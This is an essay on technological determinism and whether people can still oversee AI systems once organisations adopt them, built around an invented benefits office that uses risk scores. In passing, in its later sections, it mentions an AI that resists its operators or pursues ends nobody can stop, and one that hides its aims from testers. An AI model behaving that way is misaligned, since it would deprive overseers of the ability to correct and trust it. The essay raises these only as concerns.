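# Technological Determinism and Human Oversight of Deployed AI

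## The question, and what technological determinism claims

Defenders of technological determinism hold that technology develops largely by its own logic, or that it largely shapes the society that uses it, and often both. Philosophers and historians have argued over these claims since the nineteenth century, mostly with mills, railways and factories in mind. Organisations now use artificial intelligence to rank job applicants, read X-rays and flag suspicious payments, often with a person assigned to catch errors. This raises a practical version of the old dispute, about whether people can still change what an AI system does once it has become part of an organisation's work.

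In an invented benefits office, a woman applies for help with her rent. A computer program compares her file with thousands of past claims and produces a risk score from 0 to 100, which estimates how likely her claim is to be false. Her score is 82. If a score is above 70 and a caseworker approves it, the office suspends payment until an investigator has looked into the claim, which takes about two months. The caseworker sees the score, a short list of the factors behind it, and two buttons. He has sixty such files to get through today, and his supervisor counts how many he closes.

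One question is whether this caseworker can change what happens to the applicant. He has a button for it, but he may lack the time to find out whether the score is wrong, or the standing to reject it without getting into trouble. Watching the office for a few weeks would do much to answer this. A second question is whether the society that runs the office could have chosen otherwise. Perhaps it could have done without risk scores, or used the same statistics to find people who were owed money and had never claimed it. Or perhaps an office of roughly this kind had to come once governments had digital files and cheap computing. This question concerns whole countries over decades, and nobody can settle it by experiment. It is easy to slip from one question to the other, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

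### Three things called technology

Some of the confusion comes from the word "technology," which can mean a made thing, such as a locomotive or a computer program. It can also mean a method of doing something, including the knowledge involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* covers both senses, defining technology as all the fabricated means people use for practical ends, plus the ways of devising and making them. The French thinker Jacques Ellul stretched the second sense furthest with his notion of "technique," which covers any method, in any field, that people choose for its efficiency. The word can also mean a whole system in which machines and people work together.

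The cultural historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, illustrated this last sense with the railroad. Besides the locomotive, a railroad needed track, bridges, stations and signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, engineers with specialised knowledge, a workforce able to keep trains moving day and night, and standard track gauges and time zones. The locomotive was a small part of this, yet it was what people pictured when they spoke of the railroad. In Leo Marx's account, the word "technology" entered English in the seventeenth century as the name of a field of study, acquired its present meaning in America only around 1900, and became popular in the 1930s. A new word was needed because older terms such as "machinery" did not fit these sprawling organisations. But he thought the word hazardous, because people who use it can easily come to treat such an organisation as one discrete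 thing that acts on its own.

In the benefits office, the artifact is the scoring program and the method is prediction from past cases. The system includes the program, the threshold of 70, the supplier's contract, the caseworkers and their targets, the tribunal that hears appeals and the law under which everyone works. The following argument confuses the system with the artifact. AI decides who gets rent support; AI is a computer program; nobody can reason with a computer program; so humans no longer control the decision. The first premise is true, if at all, of the system, while the next two are true of the artifact. Officials chose the threshold and set the caseworkers' target, and they can revise both. A supplier can make the reverse mistake in its own favour by arguing that the program only produces a number, which anyone is free to ignore. The program does only produce a number, but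 it does not follow that anyone in that office is in a position to ignore it.

The strength of the determinist claim also depends on what "technology" means. If it means the whole system, including people and rules, the claim that technology shapes society is nearly empty, because the system already includes much of society. If it means the artifact alone, the claim is stronger and usually much harder to defend. An argument for the claim in the first sense does not support conclusions that rely on the second.

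### From the hand-mill to the computer

Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection he edited with Leo Marx, traced the modern debate to a remark by Karl Marx. Karl Marx wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. The remark is an excellent summary of determinism but poor history. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, pointed to work by the medievalist Marc Bloch, which suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract dues from peasants more easily at a central water mill. If that is right, the lords influenced the choice of mill more than it influenced them.

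People have long disagreed about whether Karl Marx was a technological determinist. Much of the dispute concerns a preface of 1859, in which he wrote that people's economic relations correspond to a given stage of their "material forces of production". MacKenzie observed that this is technological determinism only if those forces are the same thing as technology, and Marx also counted human labour and skill among them. The verb "determine" is also ambiguous, since it can mean to settle an outcome or to set limits. In the second sense, technology would limit what people can do, but they could push against those limits. Peter Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, noted that readers have found everything from soft to hard determinism in the preface. On MacKenzie's reading, when Marx examined factory machinery at length in *Capital*, he argued that social relations had shaped the machines.

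In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner revived technological determinism in a careful form by asking separately whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes particular social relations on the people who use it.

Heilbroner answered yes to the first question, at least for the technology of production in societies that pursue it. He offered three pieces of evidence: inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, technology seldom leaps ahead (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and its general direction seems predictable. He explained these patterns by two constraints. An age can't build what it lacks the knowledge for, and it also needs the right skills and industries. A steam engine requires someone who can cast large iron cylinders accurately, and a steam engine industry requires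 many other trades to adapt around it. Heilbroner did not regard this as proof, and he conceded that he knew of no empirical studies of the question. The argument from simultaneous invention is weaker than it looks, because rival inventors usually share a market as well as a body of knowledge, so a social explanation fits about equally well. The argument from constraints is better, but it shows only what order the steps must come in, not that anyone has to take them.

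Heilbroner was more guarded on the second question. Craftsmen worked the hand-mill at home at varying hours, while the steam-mill required operatives to come to the factory and keep the machine's hours. Each needed its own kind of supervision. But the Soviet Union, which had no capitalists, ran much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner amended Marx to say that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial *manager*. He wrote that nobody could tell whether the computer would bring the capitalist or the commissar, but that it would surely bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", both of whom are present in our invented office.

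He ended by suggesting that determinism is the problem of a particular epoch, in which the forces of technical change have broken loose while the agencies that might control them are still rudimentary. This bears directly on oversight, because it implies that the degree to which machines make history varies over time and could fall if those agencies grew stronger.

### Bimber's three readings, and the hard and soft versions

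By the time Smith and Leo Marx reprinted Heilbroner's article, writers were using "technological determinism" for several ideas. Their contributor Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, sorted these into three accounts. *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the collection on the blog The Frailest Thing, lists them as normative, nomological and unintended-consequences. Asking whether the car produced the modern suburb is a fair test of each.

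On the normative reading, technology governs a society when its members let efficiency and output replace political and ethical standards. For example, traffic engineers judge a street by how many vehicles use it per hour, and the council accepts that measure and keeps widening the street until hardly anyone wants to walk there. This may well describe many cities, but the cause is a standard that people adopted and could drop, and the car explains little beyond being what the standard counts.

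"Nomological" comes from the Greek for law, and the nomological claim is that a certain technology leads to a certain social order as a matter of law, whatever anybody wants. Under such a law, any society with cheap cars would have to sprawl. That law is false, because the Dutch and the Americans have driven much the same cars for generations, yet Dutch towns are full of bicycles and far more compact than American ones. A determinist can retreat to the weaker law that wherever most households own cars, there will be paved roads, licences, insurance and traffic police. This is much more plausible, and about as strong as Heilbroner's forecast of technicians and bureaucrats. The reviewer treats Heilbroner's article, including that forecast, as the typical nomological account.

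The remaining reading starts from the fact that technology has unintended effects. Early motorists did not intend to create smog or empty downtown shops. But tax laws and wars have unintended effects too, so this is not unique to technology. An unforeseen effect is also not necessarily unavoidable. Cities that had not foreseen smog later passed laws against it.

According to The Frailest Thing, Bimber concluded that only the nomological account should be called technological determinism, that a theory of history that met its requirements would be implausible, and that the debate would be clearer without the term. He has a strong case on the definition, but something that falls outside it can still do harm. In the benefits office, the supervisor's count of closed files is a small example of the normative kind, and it may affect the applicant more than any law of history would.

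Smith and Leo Marx drew a different distinction, between hard and soft determinism, based on how far technology causes social change. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, take their definitions from the media scholar David Gunkel. Hard determinists hold that technology is a sufficient or a necessary condition of social change, while soft determinists hold that it is a key factor that may contribute to change. The car meets neither of the hard determinist's conditions. It was not necessary for suburbs, since trams and railways had already created them around Boston and London in the nineteenth century, and the Dutch case shows that it was not sufficient for sprawl. Few scholars would defend hard determinism outright, but people still explain events in ways that assume it. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military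 historians can slip into it without saying so, and the familiar claim that the machine gun alone produced the trenches of the First World War looks like an example.

The soft version passes the test, because cheap cars did help put low-density living within reach of millions, alongside mortgage policy, road budgets and zoning rules. But almost any major invention is a key factor in something, so to be informative, a soft determinist has to say how large a factor it was and compared with what.

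### Two theses under one name

The most important distinction here is MacKenzie's, between the thesis that machines make history and the thesis that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes. In *Subversive Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg traced determinism to the second thesis, the assumption that technologies have a functional logic that can be explained without mentioning society. Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner are the best-known writers on that theme. People so often assert the two theses together that they mistake an objection to one for an objection to both, though either can be true while the other is false.

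The system of interchangeable parts, in which a factory makes components so uniform that any one of them fits any product, is an example of a technology that shaped society without being autonomous. In Heilbroner's account, the French introduced the system first and the English did so independently, but it failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the state backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions in the way. Its adoption depended on these conditions rather than on any inner logic, but once in place it changed factories and the work of everyone in them.

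Conversely, an invention might be inevitable and still not cause the social change that arrives with it. The typewriter might be an example, if engineers anywhere would have arrived at the same machine for purely mechanical reasons. Engineers used to credit it with bringing women into office work. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, whom Heilbroner quotes, replied that Japan had women office workers too, and that its typewriters had contributed practically nothing to that.

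The same holds for the risk score. It could be that any government with digital records would eventually have had the idea, and that the score changes very little because caseworkers suspend the same people they would have suspended anyway. It could equally be that a minister ordered the program after a newspaper scandal but could easily have decided not to, and that it has greatly changed who gets paid. One has to study how the program came to exist to learn about its autonomy, and compare offices that use it with offices that do not to learn about its influence.

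### Why one office cannot settle the matter

Human oversight is the task of monitoring a system in use, noticing errors and intervening. An overseer is any person or body with that task, such as the caseworker, his manager, the tribunal that hears the applicant's appeal, or a regulator with power to order the program out of service. Leverage is how much outcomes differ from those the same system would produce without an overseer. Suppose the program alone would suspend 100 claims out of 1,000. If the office suspends the same 100 with the caseworker overseeing the program, he has no leverage, however carefully he read the files. If he releases 40 of them, he has a good deal of leverage, though this doesn't show whether he released the right 40. To have any leverage, he needs time and information, among other things.

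An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself to complete a task. In this office, an agent might request the applicant's bank records, compare them with her claim, write to her and stop the payment before anyone opens the file. Engineers call such agents autonomous, meaning they work without supervision. The autonomy of technology is an unrelated thesis about how inventions come about.

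Suppose an observer finds that the caseworker approves every score put in front of him. Oversight in that office has failed, but this doesn't establish determinism, which is a claim about which alternatives were open. A single office shows only what happened under one arrangement. The failure may come from the sixty files a day, a number that a manager chose and could halve. A neighbouring office might run the same program with shorter queues and release a third of the claims. Even if every caseworker in the country approved every score, the legislature could still scrap the program, which would be oversight by a different overseer. The evidence would begin to support determinism if the same failure appeared under every arrangement that anyone had tried.

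The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if every rich state with digital records ends up scoring its claimants, it does not follow that this applicant loses her rent money. The spread of the car may have been inevitable, but each driver could still brake. Heilbroner predicted that there would be bureaucrats, not what a bureaucrat would decide on a given file. The historian Thomas Misa, another contributor to the 1994 collection, made the point more generally. According to the summary in The Frailest Thing, he held that determinist claims belong to the study of whole societies and do not hold up in close studies of particular cases, while close studies miss the large trends. He recommended studying institutions of middling size, those between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state. A determinism strong enough to fix the caseworker's every click would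 have to fix everyone's every act, and technology would then have no special part in it.

The two questions can still affect each other. If competition or tight budgets steadily eliminated the offices that gave caseworkers time to think, pressure on whole societies would eventually affect individual caseworkers. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has built a theory of determinism on pressures of this general sort. Beliefs about technology can also link the two questions. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people think it does. A head of service who thinks automated scoring is inevitable and caseworkers are obsolete has little reason to pay for a second caseworker,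 so the queue stays at sixty.

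## The view that technology follows its own logic

A head of service who thinks automated scoring was inevitable could find support in Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954), the fullest defence of the view that technology is autonomous. Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of activity. Because the definition is tied to a stage of development, "absolute" must mean that no method available at the time works better. Machines are a small part of technique in this sense, which also includes filing systems, propaganda campaigns and the supervisor's count of closed files in the invented benefits office.

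### From efficiency to the end of choice

Ellul argued that modern institutions measure methods against each other and take the most efficient. Once somebody has done the measuring, he thought, there is nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. In his view, surgeons adopt a new operation because it has become feasible, without making a choice. Part of his evidence was the outrage directed at anyone who objects. A union leader who called productivity a social scourge in a recession was fiercely condemned, because he had put a personal judgement ahead of the rule that people must produce whatever they can.

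The next step in the argument is that efficient methods create problems that only further methods can solve. Disposal units in kitchen sinks save people a chore, but the waste pollutes the rivers. Towns then have to purify the water, and because the bacteria that break down the waste need a great deal of oxygen, someone must work out how to add oxygen to a river. Ellul drew two laws from cases like this: technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically because methods combine. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs, such as a loom and a dentist's drill, are useless, so the number of pairs is a reason to expect growth but does not determine its rate.

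Ellul argued that people who refuse to adopt the most efficient means face a dilemma. If they keep to traditional or moral means, they will lose to those who don't. If they adopt the efficient means, they may win, but only by giving up the freedom they wanted to defend. This premise depends on competition, so it is weaker where competition is weaker. Ellul concluded that the choice of method is no longer a real choice, and that the human being has become "a device for recording effects and results", a job that a machine could do.

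The benefits office fits this pattern well enough, since software comes to govern rent support without anyone deciding that it should. The office buys the scoring program because it finds more false claims per hour of staff time than caseworkers do unaided. Many suspended applicants appeal, so the tribunal buys a second program to sort the appeals. One caseworker insists on reading every file in full and closes twelve a day while her colleagues close sixty. At the end of the year, her manager moves her to the post room.

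Ellul also expected methods to spread to every case where they could be used. In 1951 the Paris police described files that showed whether they had ever suspected a person of anything, even if no legal proceedings had followed. He thought such files would grow even if the police meant no harm, because officers who want to be sure of catching criminals have to watch everybody. The benefits office scores every applicant for much the same reason, to find the few who are lying.

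### Winner's four ideas

Langdon Winner took up the theme from Ellul in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He found the idea that technology has escaped human control bizarre on its face, and asked why so many sensible people believed it. He concluded that they had noticed several real processes, which he tried to describe without assuming that machines have a will.

By technological drift he meant change that comes about through the unintended consequences of many innovations, without anyone directing the overall result. One of his best examples comes from Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland after snowmobiles reached them in the 1960s. These reindeer herders deliberately adopted the machines to speed up the annual roundup, but they did not choose the changes that followed. A single fast roundup was now enough, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals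 tame. The reindeer went wild and bore fewer calves, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. The machines cost cash, many families sold their animals, and a community of near equals soon became unequal.

Winner thought "drift" was a better name than "determinism" for the situation Heilbroner had described, in which technical change outruns the agencies that might control it. But he thought the drift was only partly accidental. He argued that industrial societies have learned that inventions bring benefits beyond those intended, and that they count on these extra benefits, so planners seldom try to prevent side effects. He called this a voluntary determinism. It also undermines the usual democratic remedy, in which people who stand to lose organise and bargain, because they often find out only after the change is established.

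A technological imperative, in Winner's sense, is a requirement that a system's surroundings change so that the system can run. Cars need fuel, repair shops and roads. Heart transplants need donor hearts, which became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them. The office does not have to want risk scores, but if it does, it must have digital files, standard categories for income and household, and thousands of past claims with recorded verdicts. Buyers rarely know all the requirements when they commit, and later refusing any one of them seems unreasonable. This is close to what the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum.

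Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. His example is the American college entrance examination, which a computer scored from pencil marks on a sheet. Many pupils spent much of their last year at school practising for it. The test could not measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. Winner did not call such changes necessary, but he found it hard to see how people could avoid them in the long run.

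The same could happen in the benefits office. It aims to pay the right people the right amount, but its software cannot record whether a decision was right, since finding out may take an appeal and six months. The software can record how many files a caseworker closes and how often he agrees with the program. Managers display these figures because they are easy to get. Then they use them in appraisals, and new recruits learn the job from colleagues whose figures are good. After a few years, the office considers a caseworker good if he closes files quickly and follows the score. He is still able and allowed to override a score of 82 and release the payment, but the office would count that as poor work even if the applicant was honest.

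Of Winner's four ideas, reverse adaptation matters most for human oversight. An overseer has to compare a system's output with some standard, and in this office the program now meets the standard by definition. Reverse adaptation is also fairly easy to check for by comparing what an organisation counted as good work before it bought its software with what it counts now. Winner gave illustrations of this kind but made no systematic comparison, so his book shows that reverse adaptation can happen but not how often it does.

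Winner's last idea is somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He argued that new technologies set the conditions of people's lives much as laws do, yet people accept them without the debate they would demand over a law. He compared this to the American founders sleeping through the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He thought somnambulism was a more accurate description than determinism. The difference is large because a sleepwalker can wake up. In a later essay, he attributed the sleepwalking partly to the belief that technology is neutral and partly to technological determinism itself.

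### Mumford's bribe and Heidegger's resources

The American critic Lewis Mumford offered a different explanation of why people go along. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he contrasted small-scale technology directed by its users with large, centralised systems that are far more powerful. Ancient centralised systems, such as the labour armies that built the pyramids, relied heavily on force. Modern ones offer what Mumford called a "magnificent bribe". People may have food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that hardly anyone enjoyed before, provided they accept what the system supplies and ask for nothing else. A caseworker who follows the score and finishes work on time has accepted a very small bribe of this kind. Mumford's account is plausible because it doesn't assume that people are stupid or coerced. However, it is hard to reconcile with the view that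 technology is autonomous, since people would not need to be bribed if they could not refuse.

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that the essence of modern technology is a way of seeing, which shapes how things appear to people before they choose anything. Everything appears as stock on hand, which his translators call "standing-reserve". A river appears as water power and a forest as timber. Ibo van de Poel notes in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* that other people also appear as means to an end. On this view, staff in the benefits office see a woman who is behind with her rent as a score of 82.

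Heidegger put the outlook before the machine. Engineers could plan a hydroelectric dam only because the river already appeared to them as a supply of energy. A causal claim would instead be that dams or computers make people see the world as a store of resources, and one could test it by studying people before and after a dam went up. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, classes Heidegger's sense of "technology" as metaphysical and describes such an outlook as an enabling condition for machines and methods alike. An enabling condition does not bring about any particular dam. Heidegger's view may help a caseworker notice what he is failing to see in a file, but it gives no reason to predict that he will approve the suspension.

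Ellul's claim is causal and historical. Heystee (2023) points out in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* that Heidegger saw a destiny going back millennia, while Ellul saw a coincidence of several conditions in Europe around the end of the eighteenth century, including a growing population and a favourable economy. This makes Ellul's claim easier to dispute, since one can ask whether the causes he named had the effects he described.

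### Whether "technology" can do anything

Ellul describes technique as selecting the means, eliminating its rivals and tolerating no moral judgement. An obvious objection is that technique is an abstraction and does nothing. Engineers write programs and officials buy them. Leo Marx called the word "technology" hazardous for this reason, and Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending whom Winner quotes, made a political version of the objection. People may be captives, Melman wrote, "but only of other men", and talk of runaway weapons draws attention away from whoever gives the orders. If he was right, Ellul's conclusion attributes power to something that cannot have it.

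Heystee replies that this is only Ellul's manner of writing. Technique exists only in what people and their machines do, so one can usually rewrite the offending sentence. "Technique eliminates the slower method" becomes "managers who compare methods drop the slower one". Economists similarly say that the market sets the price of wheat without believing that the market is a person, and still no single farmer can change the price. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, add that there may be no one secretly in control of the system, because the inventors, managers and politicians involved each understand and control only a fragment of it.

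The rewriting preserves a good deal of Ellul's argument, but the managers in the new sentence have reasons for dropping the slower method, and other people can change those reasons. If the managers' budget depends on the number of files closed, the finance ministry could make it depend on something else. Heystee concedes that he cannot always keep up the rewriting, especially when he reaches the autonomy of technique, which is the claim in dispute. Someone who controls only one part of a system may also control the part that matters. For example, the official who can move the threshold from 70 to 90 does not need to understand the whole welfare state.

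### Efficient at what?

Another objection is to the premise that institutions simply adopt the most efficient method. Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, so which method is most efficient depends on what someone chooses to count as each. The scoring program may well be more efficient if the office counts false claims stopped per hour of staff time. It may be less efficient if the office counts correct payments, or tenants who keep their homes.

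Ellul came close to granting that people choose the goals technology serves. He wrote that no choice remains once somebody has stipulated the desired result, but somebody still has to choose that result. He also observed that when people abandon an excellent method, it is because they have found it less efficient from another point of view. His critics mean the same thing when they say that people have chosen another goal.

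Costs raise the same difficulty. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States Congress capped what the operators of nuclear plants would owe after an accident. Hanks and Hanks write that full insurance would have made nuclear power prohibitively expensive. So whether nuclear power was efficient depended partly on Congress's decision about who would pay for a disaster. By Winner's account, the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, used a different test, asking whether a machine improved the product and the work. Andrew Feenberg and the constructivists have built a rival theory of technology on disagreements like these.

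The best reply draws on reverse adaptation. Instead of setting a goal and then looking for a method, people often choose goals that their existing methods can measure, and then efficiency seems to decide everything. Hanks and Hanks similarly read Ellul as saying that efficiency has become the value by which institutions justify what they do, whether or not a given change delivers it, so commercial flops such as the Apple Newton, an early handheld computer, do not refute him. This reading is reasonable and describes many offices, but it turns Ellul's thesis into something like Bimber's normative account, which depends on a standard that people can drop.

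### What would count against the thesis

Ellul's defenders sometimes risk making his thesis compatible with every possible event, which would leave it explaining little. Hanks and Hanks ask how technology can be out of control when the American environmental movement won a federal agency and laws on clean air and water. They answer that such victories are real but take place inside a larger system that sets the conditions for change. They also cite the scrubbers that clean the smoke from power stations as a case of technology supplying both the problem and the solution. By that standard, both pollution and its cleanup count as support for Ellul.

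They treat Japan similarly. Its rulers restricted firearms, which threatened the standing of the samurai, and kept the restrictions until foreign powers alarmed the country in the nineteenth century. Hanks and Hanks accept that this was a real retreat, but they see its end as an example of the tendency towards technical progress. Yet the retreat lasted for generations, and anybody living through it would have been right to say that the country had a choice. It ended because of a military threat from abroad, so the case is better evidence of the effects of competition than of any logic internal to guns.

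Ellul partly anticipated the charge. In a 1964 foreword, he denied being a fatalist and called his forecast a probability that events could prove wrong. He listed three that would do so: a general war, an intervention by God, and a growing number of people who saw the threat to their freedom and resolved to change course. But he added that sociology could not take any of them into account, so they would excuse a failed forecast without making it testable.

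Ellul called it the principal law of the age that people use every technique as soon as it is available, without regard to good or evil. His chief example was the atomic bomb. The United States dropped two in 1945, and no state has used one in war in the eight decades since, although several have kept them ready. If deterrence counts as a kind of use, as a defender might say, the law no longer rules anything out. The claim fails as a strict law, but it is plausible that people tend to find it hard to leave a powerful tool alone. Swer observes that most writers labelled determinists mean that technology shapes or limits what societies do. Ellul is more interesting on that reading, but a tendency cannot show that any particular choice was unreal.

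### What Ellul and Winner thought people could do

Ellul did not deny that individuals act freely, but he said that their acts were invisible at the level he studied, that of large groups and long trends, and that for the time being they had no influence on social mechanisms. His theory therefore leaves open whether the caseworker will override the 82, but it implies that an override will not change the office. For Ellul, freedom meant overcoming necessity, and the first free act was to recognise necessity for what it was. He wrote that he did not yet know what should come next. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that he had earlier sent a paper to a conference on technology whose editor hoped to bring technology under the control of reason. Ellul doubted that this was still possible.

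Winner suggested, more practically, that the people who will live with a system should take part in designing it, that non-experts should be able to understand it, and that it should be easy to alter. He admitted that this sounded utopian, because existing systems are already in place. So he also proposed a method of inquiry, which he called epistemological Luddism. A group agrees in advance to disconnect a system for a time, without smashing anything, and studies what happens. Its members note what they miss and what they find they can do without, and only then decide whether to reconnect it.

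An office could try this by switching off its risk scores for a month. It would learn how many decisions change and whether its staff can still assess a claim unaided. The result might support either side. If the work goes on much as before, the program was less necessary than people supposed. If managers cannot switch it off even for a week, because the payment system requires a score for every claim, that dependence is an example of Winner's imperatives.

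### Out of control before AI

According to van de Poel, most philosophers of technology have given up the idea that technology is an autonomous force, though it remains common in popular debate, including in the fear that AI will take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety warn that people may build an AI that pursues its own ends and that nobody can stop. Heystee revives the idea of autonomous technology to argue that this has already happened to technology as a whole. He calls something out of control if it runs counter to human purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. He argues that a society organised for maximum efficiency, whatever its members want, fits that description and did so long before chatbots existed.

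The comparison is useful because an office that maximises closed files and an AI that maximises a badly chosen target go wrong in much the same way. But Heystee's argument has the same weaknesses as Ellul's. It assumes that efficiency is an end separate from human purposes, when efficiency is always efficiency at something that somebody wanted. It also shifts between whole societies and individual systems. A society with no overall direction may still be able to switch off a particular program, and an AI agent that resisted its operators would be dangerous even in a society with excellent purposes. So Heystee has not shown that Bostrom's worry is redundant. His argument is stronger against anyone who thinks it enough for an AI system to do what its owner asks. The scoring program does exactly what the benefits office asked, and the honest applicant still waits two months for her rent money.

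## The argument that competition leaves no choice

Ellul thought that people who refuse the most efficient method lose to those who adopt it. This was one of several arguments he made, but Allan Dafoe built a whole theory on it, military-economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). The theory attributes technology's apparent inevitability to rivalry between groups of people, so it does not require technology to have an inner logic. Several recent arguments about AI have the same structure.

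### How selection could drive history

The theory has three premises. Groups compete intensely and for a long time, in trade or in war. New technology makes new arrangements possible, such as factories, conscript armies or automated offices. Some of these arrangements beat others. Dafoe inferred that the groups with winning arrangements spread, and that societies gradually come to fit the competition, whatever their members would have preferred.

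The argument relies on variation and selection, as in evolutionary biology. Suppose ten small kingdoms arm themselves in ten different ways, each following a local tradition. One happens to drill its peasants with muskets, and it conquers two neighbours. Three others copy it out of fear. Half of the eight surviving kingdoms now drill peasants with muskets, although only one started out that way and nobody planned the result. Each king would give a different reason for his choice, and the reasons might all be sincere.

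Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and that people decide whether to walk through it. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage by walking through, the others have to follow or lose resources to it.

Dafoe uses the idea of vicarious selection, which he took from the history of aircraft design, to explain how competition can shape groups even though wars and bankruptcies are rare. Engineers find a good wing by testing models in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another. Groups likewise imagine the competition and adopt in advance the goals that would win it. The benefits office cannot go bankrupt, but its head may compare its cost per claim with that of other offices and cut caseworkers as though it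 could.

Vicarious selection makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Dafoe conceded that where he sees groups anticipating competition, someone else could see an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. If the head of service buys the scoring program for fear of falling behind, and that fear counts as competition, almost any fear could count. The two explanations lead to different predictions about groups without serious rivals. If competition is the cause, these groups should drift away from the winning pattern over the decades, whereas an ideology could keep them there.

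### Japan and the steamships

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately rejected what competition favoured, to see what ended the rejection. He chose Japan, whose long restriction of firearms Hanks and Hanks also discuss. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought the gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japanese gunmaking fell a long way behind Europe's. Dafoe overstated the decline when he told 80,000 Hours that Japan lost the technology altogether, since farmers kept matchlocks to frighten animals off their crops.

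In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan to demand trade, with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again the next year, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and by the Second World War Japan was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

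The case shows clearly that outside force can end a choice, although this one had lasted for about ten generations. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, attributed much of that endurance to the sea, because a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat of invasion far sooner. After Perry, Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then on Germany's, so competition ruled out the old arrangement but left more than one possible replacement. Dafoe chose the case because it was unusually clear-cut, so it illustrates the mechanism but cannot show how often the mechanism operates.

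Dafoe's other example is less clear-cut. Drawing on Thomas Hughes, he said that Britain kept local power stations, which suited its taste for local democracy, until the cost became excessive around the Second World War and it adopted a national grid. But it was in 1926, in peacetime, that Parliament created the body that built the grid. Cost may well explain the change, but the wartime crisis implied by his account does not.

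### The traffic jam

Dafoe's claim about scale is separate from his claim about competition, and arguably more useful. He compared technological history to a traffic jam. Each driver decides when to brake and accelerate, and every car moves forward, but the jam usually moves slowly backwards because cars leave it at the front and join it at the back. No driver chose this, and even if they all truthfully explained why they braked, you still wouldn't know which way the jam was moving.

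Like Misa, Dafoe thinks that scholars tend to find human choice when they study cases closely and determinism when they study whole centuries. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be a mistake to dismiss the long-run patterns for lack of a mechanism. Someone who noticed that high tides follow the Moon would have been right long before anyone could explain it. He proposes competition as the mechanism behind the long trends in technology.

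The analogy also shows where control might remain. A road authority can often prevent a jam by limiting how many cars enter the motorway each minute, without controlling how anyone drives. Similarly, a higher authority may be able to change a pattern that nobody at a lower level chose. Such an authority usually exists within a country, but there may be none to govern competition between countries.

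### Where Dafoe thinks effort still counts

At the time of the interview, Dafoe directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, a job that makes little sense unless effort can change something. He advised people to avoid efforts that the system will counteract with equal force. One promising time to act is the start of a large investment in infrastructure, before money and expertise have accumulated behind one path. He was cautious even about this, because he thinks people overstate how often a different early choice would have lasted.

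Dafoe was more hopeful about safety work that the market would not supply in time. His example was the seat belt, which could have been invented without the car engine and been ready when cars first spread, instead of decades later. Safety researchers made less difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They helped to develop the technique, but companies needed it to make products that anyone would use, so Dafoe guessed that without those researchers it might have arrived about two years later. He therefore favours work on problems that won't trouble customers until late, such as an AI system that hides its aims from the people testing it.

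This leaves a fairly narrow role for choice. Dafoe added that to steer between two technologies, someone has to find two that would work and foresee where each leads. Still, two years can matter a great deal if the danger falls within them. He also said that much depends on who is in the room at critical moments in history. This fits his theory if individuals can determine the timing and form of a change even though they cannot reverse its general direction.

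### A stream running into a valley

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, draw a much stronger conclusion. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI that replaces workers entirely is inevitable, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

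They argue first that people discover technologies in a fixed order, soon after each becomes possible. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. The simultaneous inventions are open to the same objection as Heilbroner's, but the Aztec comparison is better evidence because the two societies shared no market.

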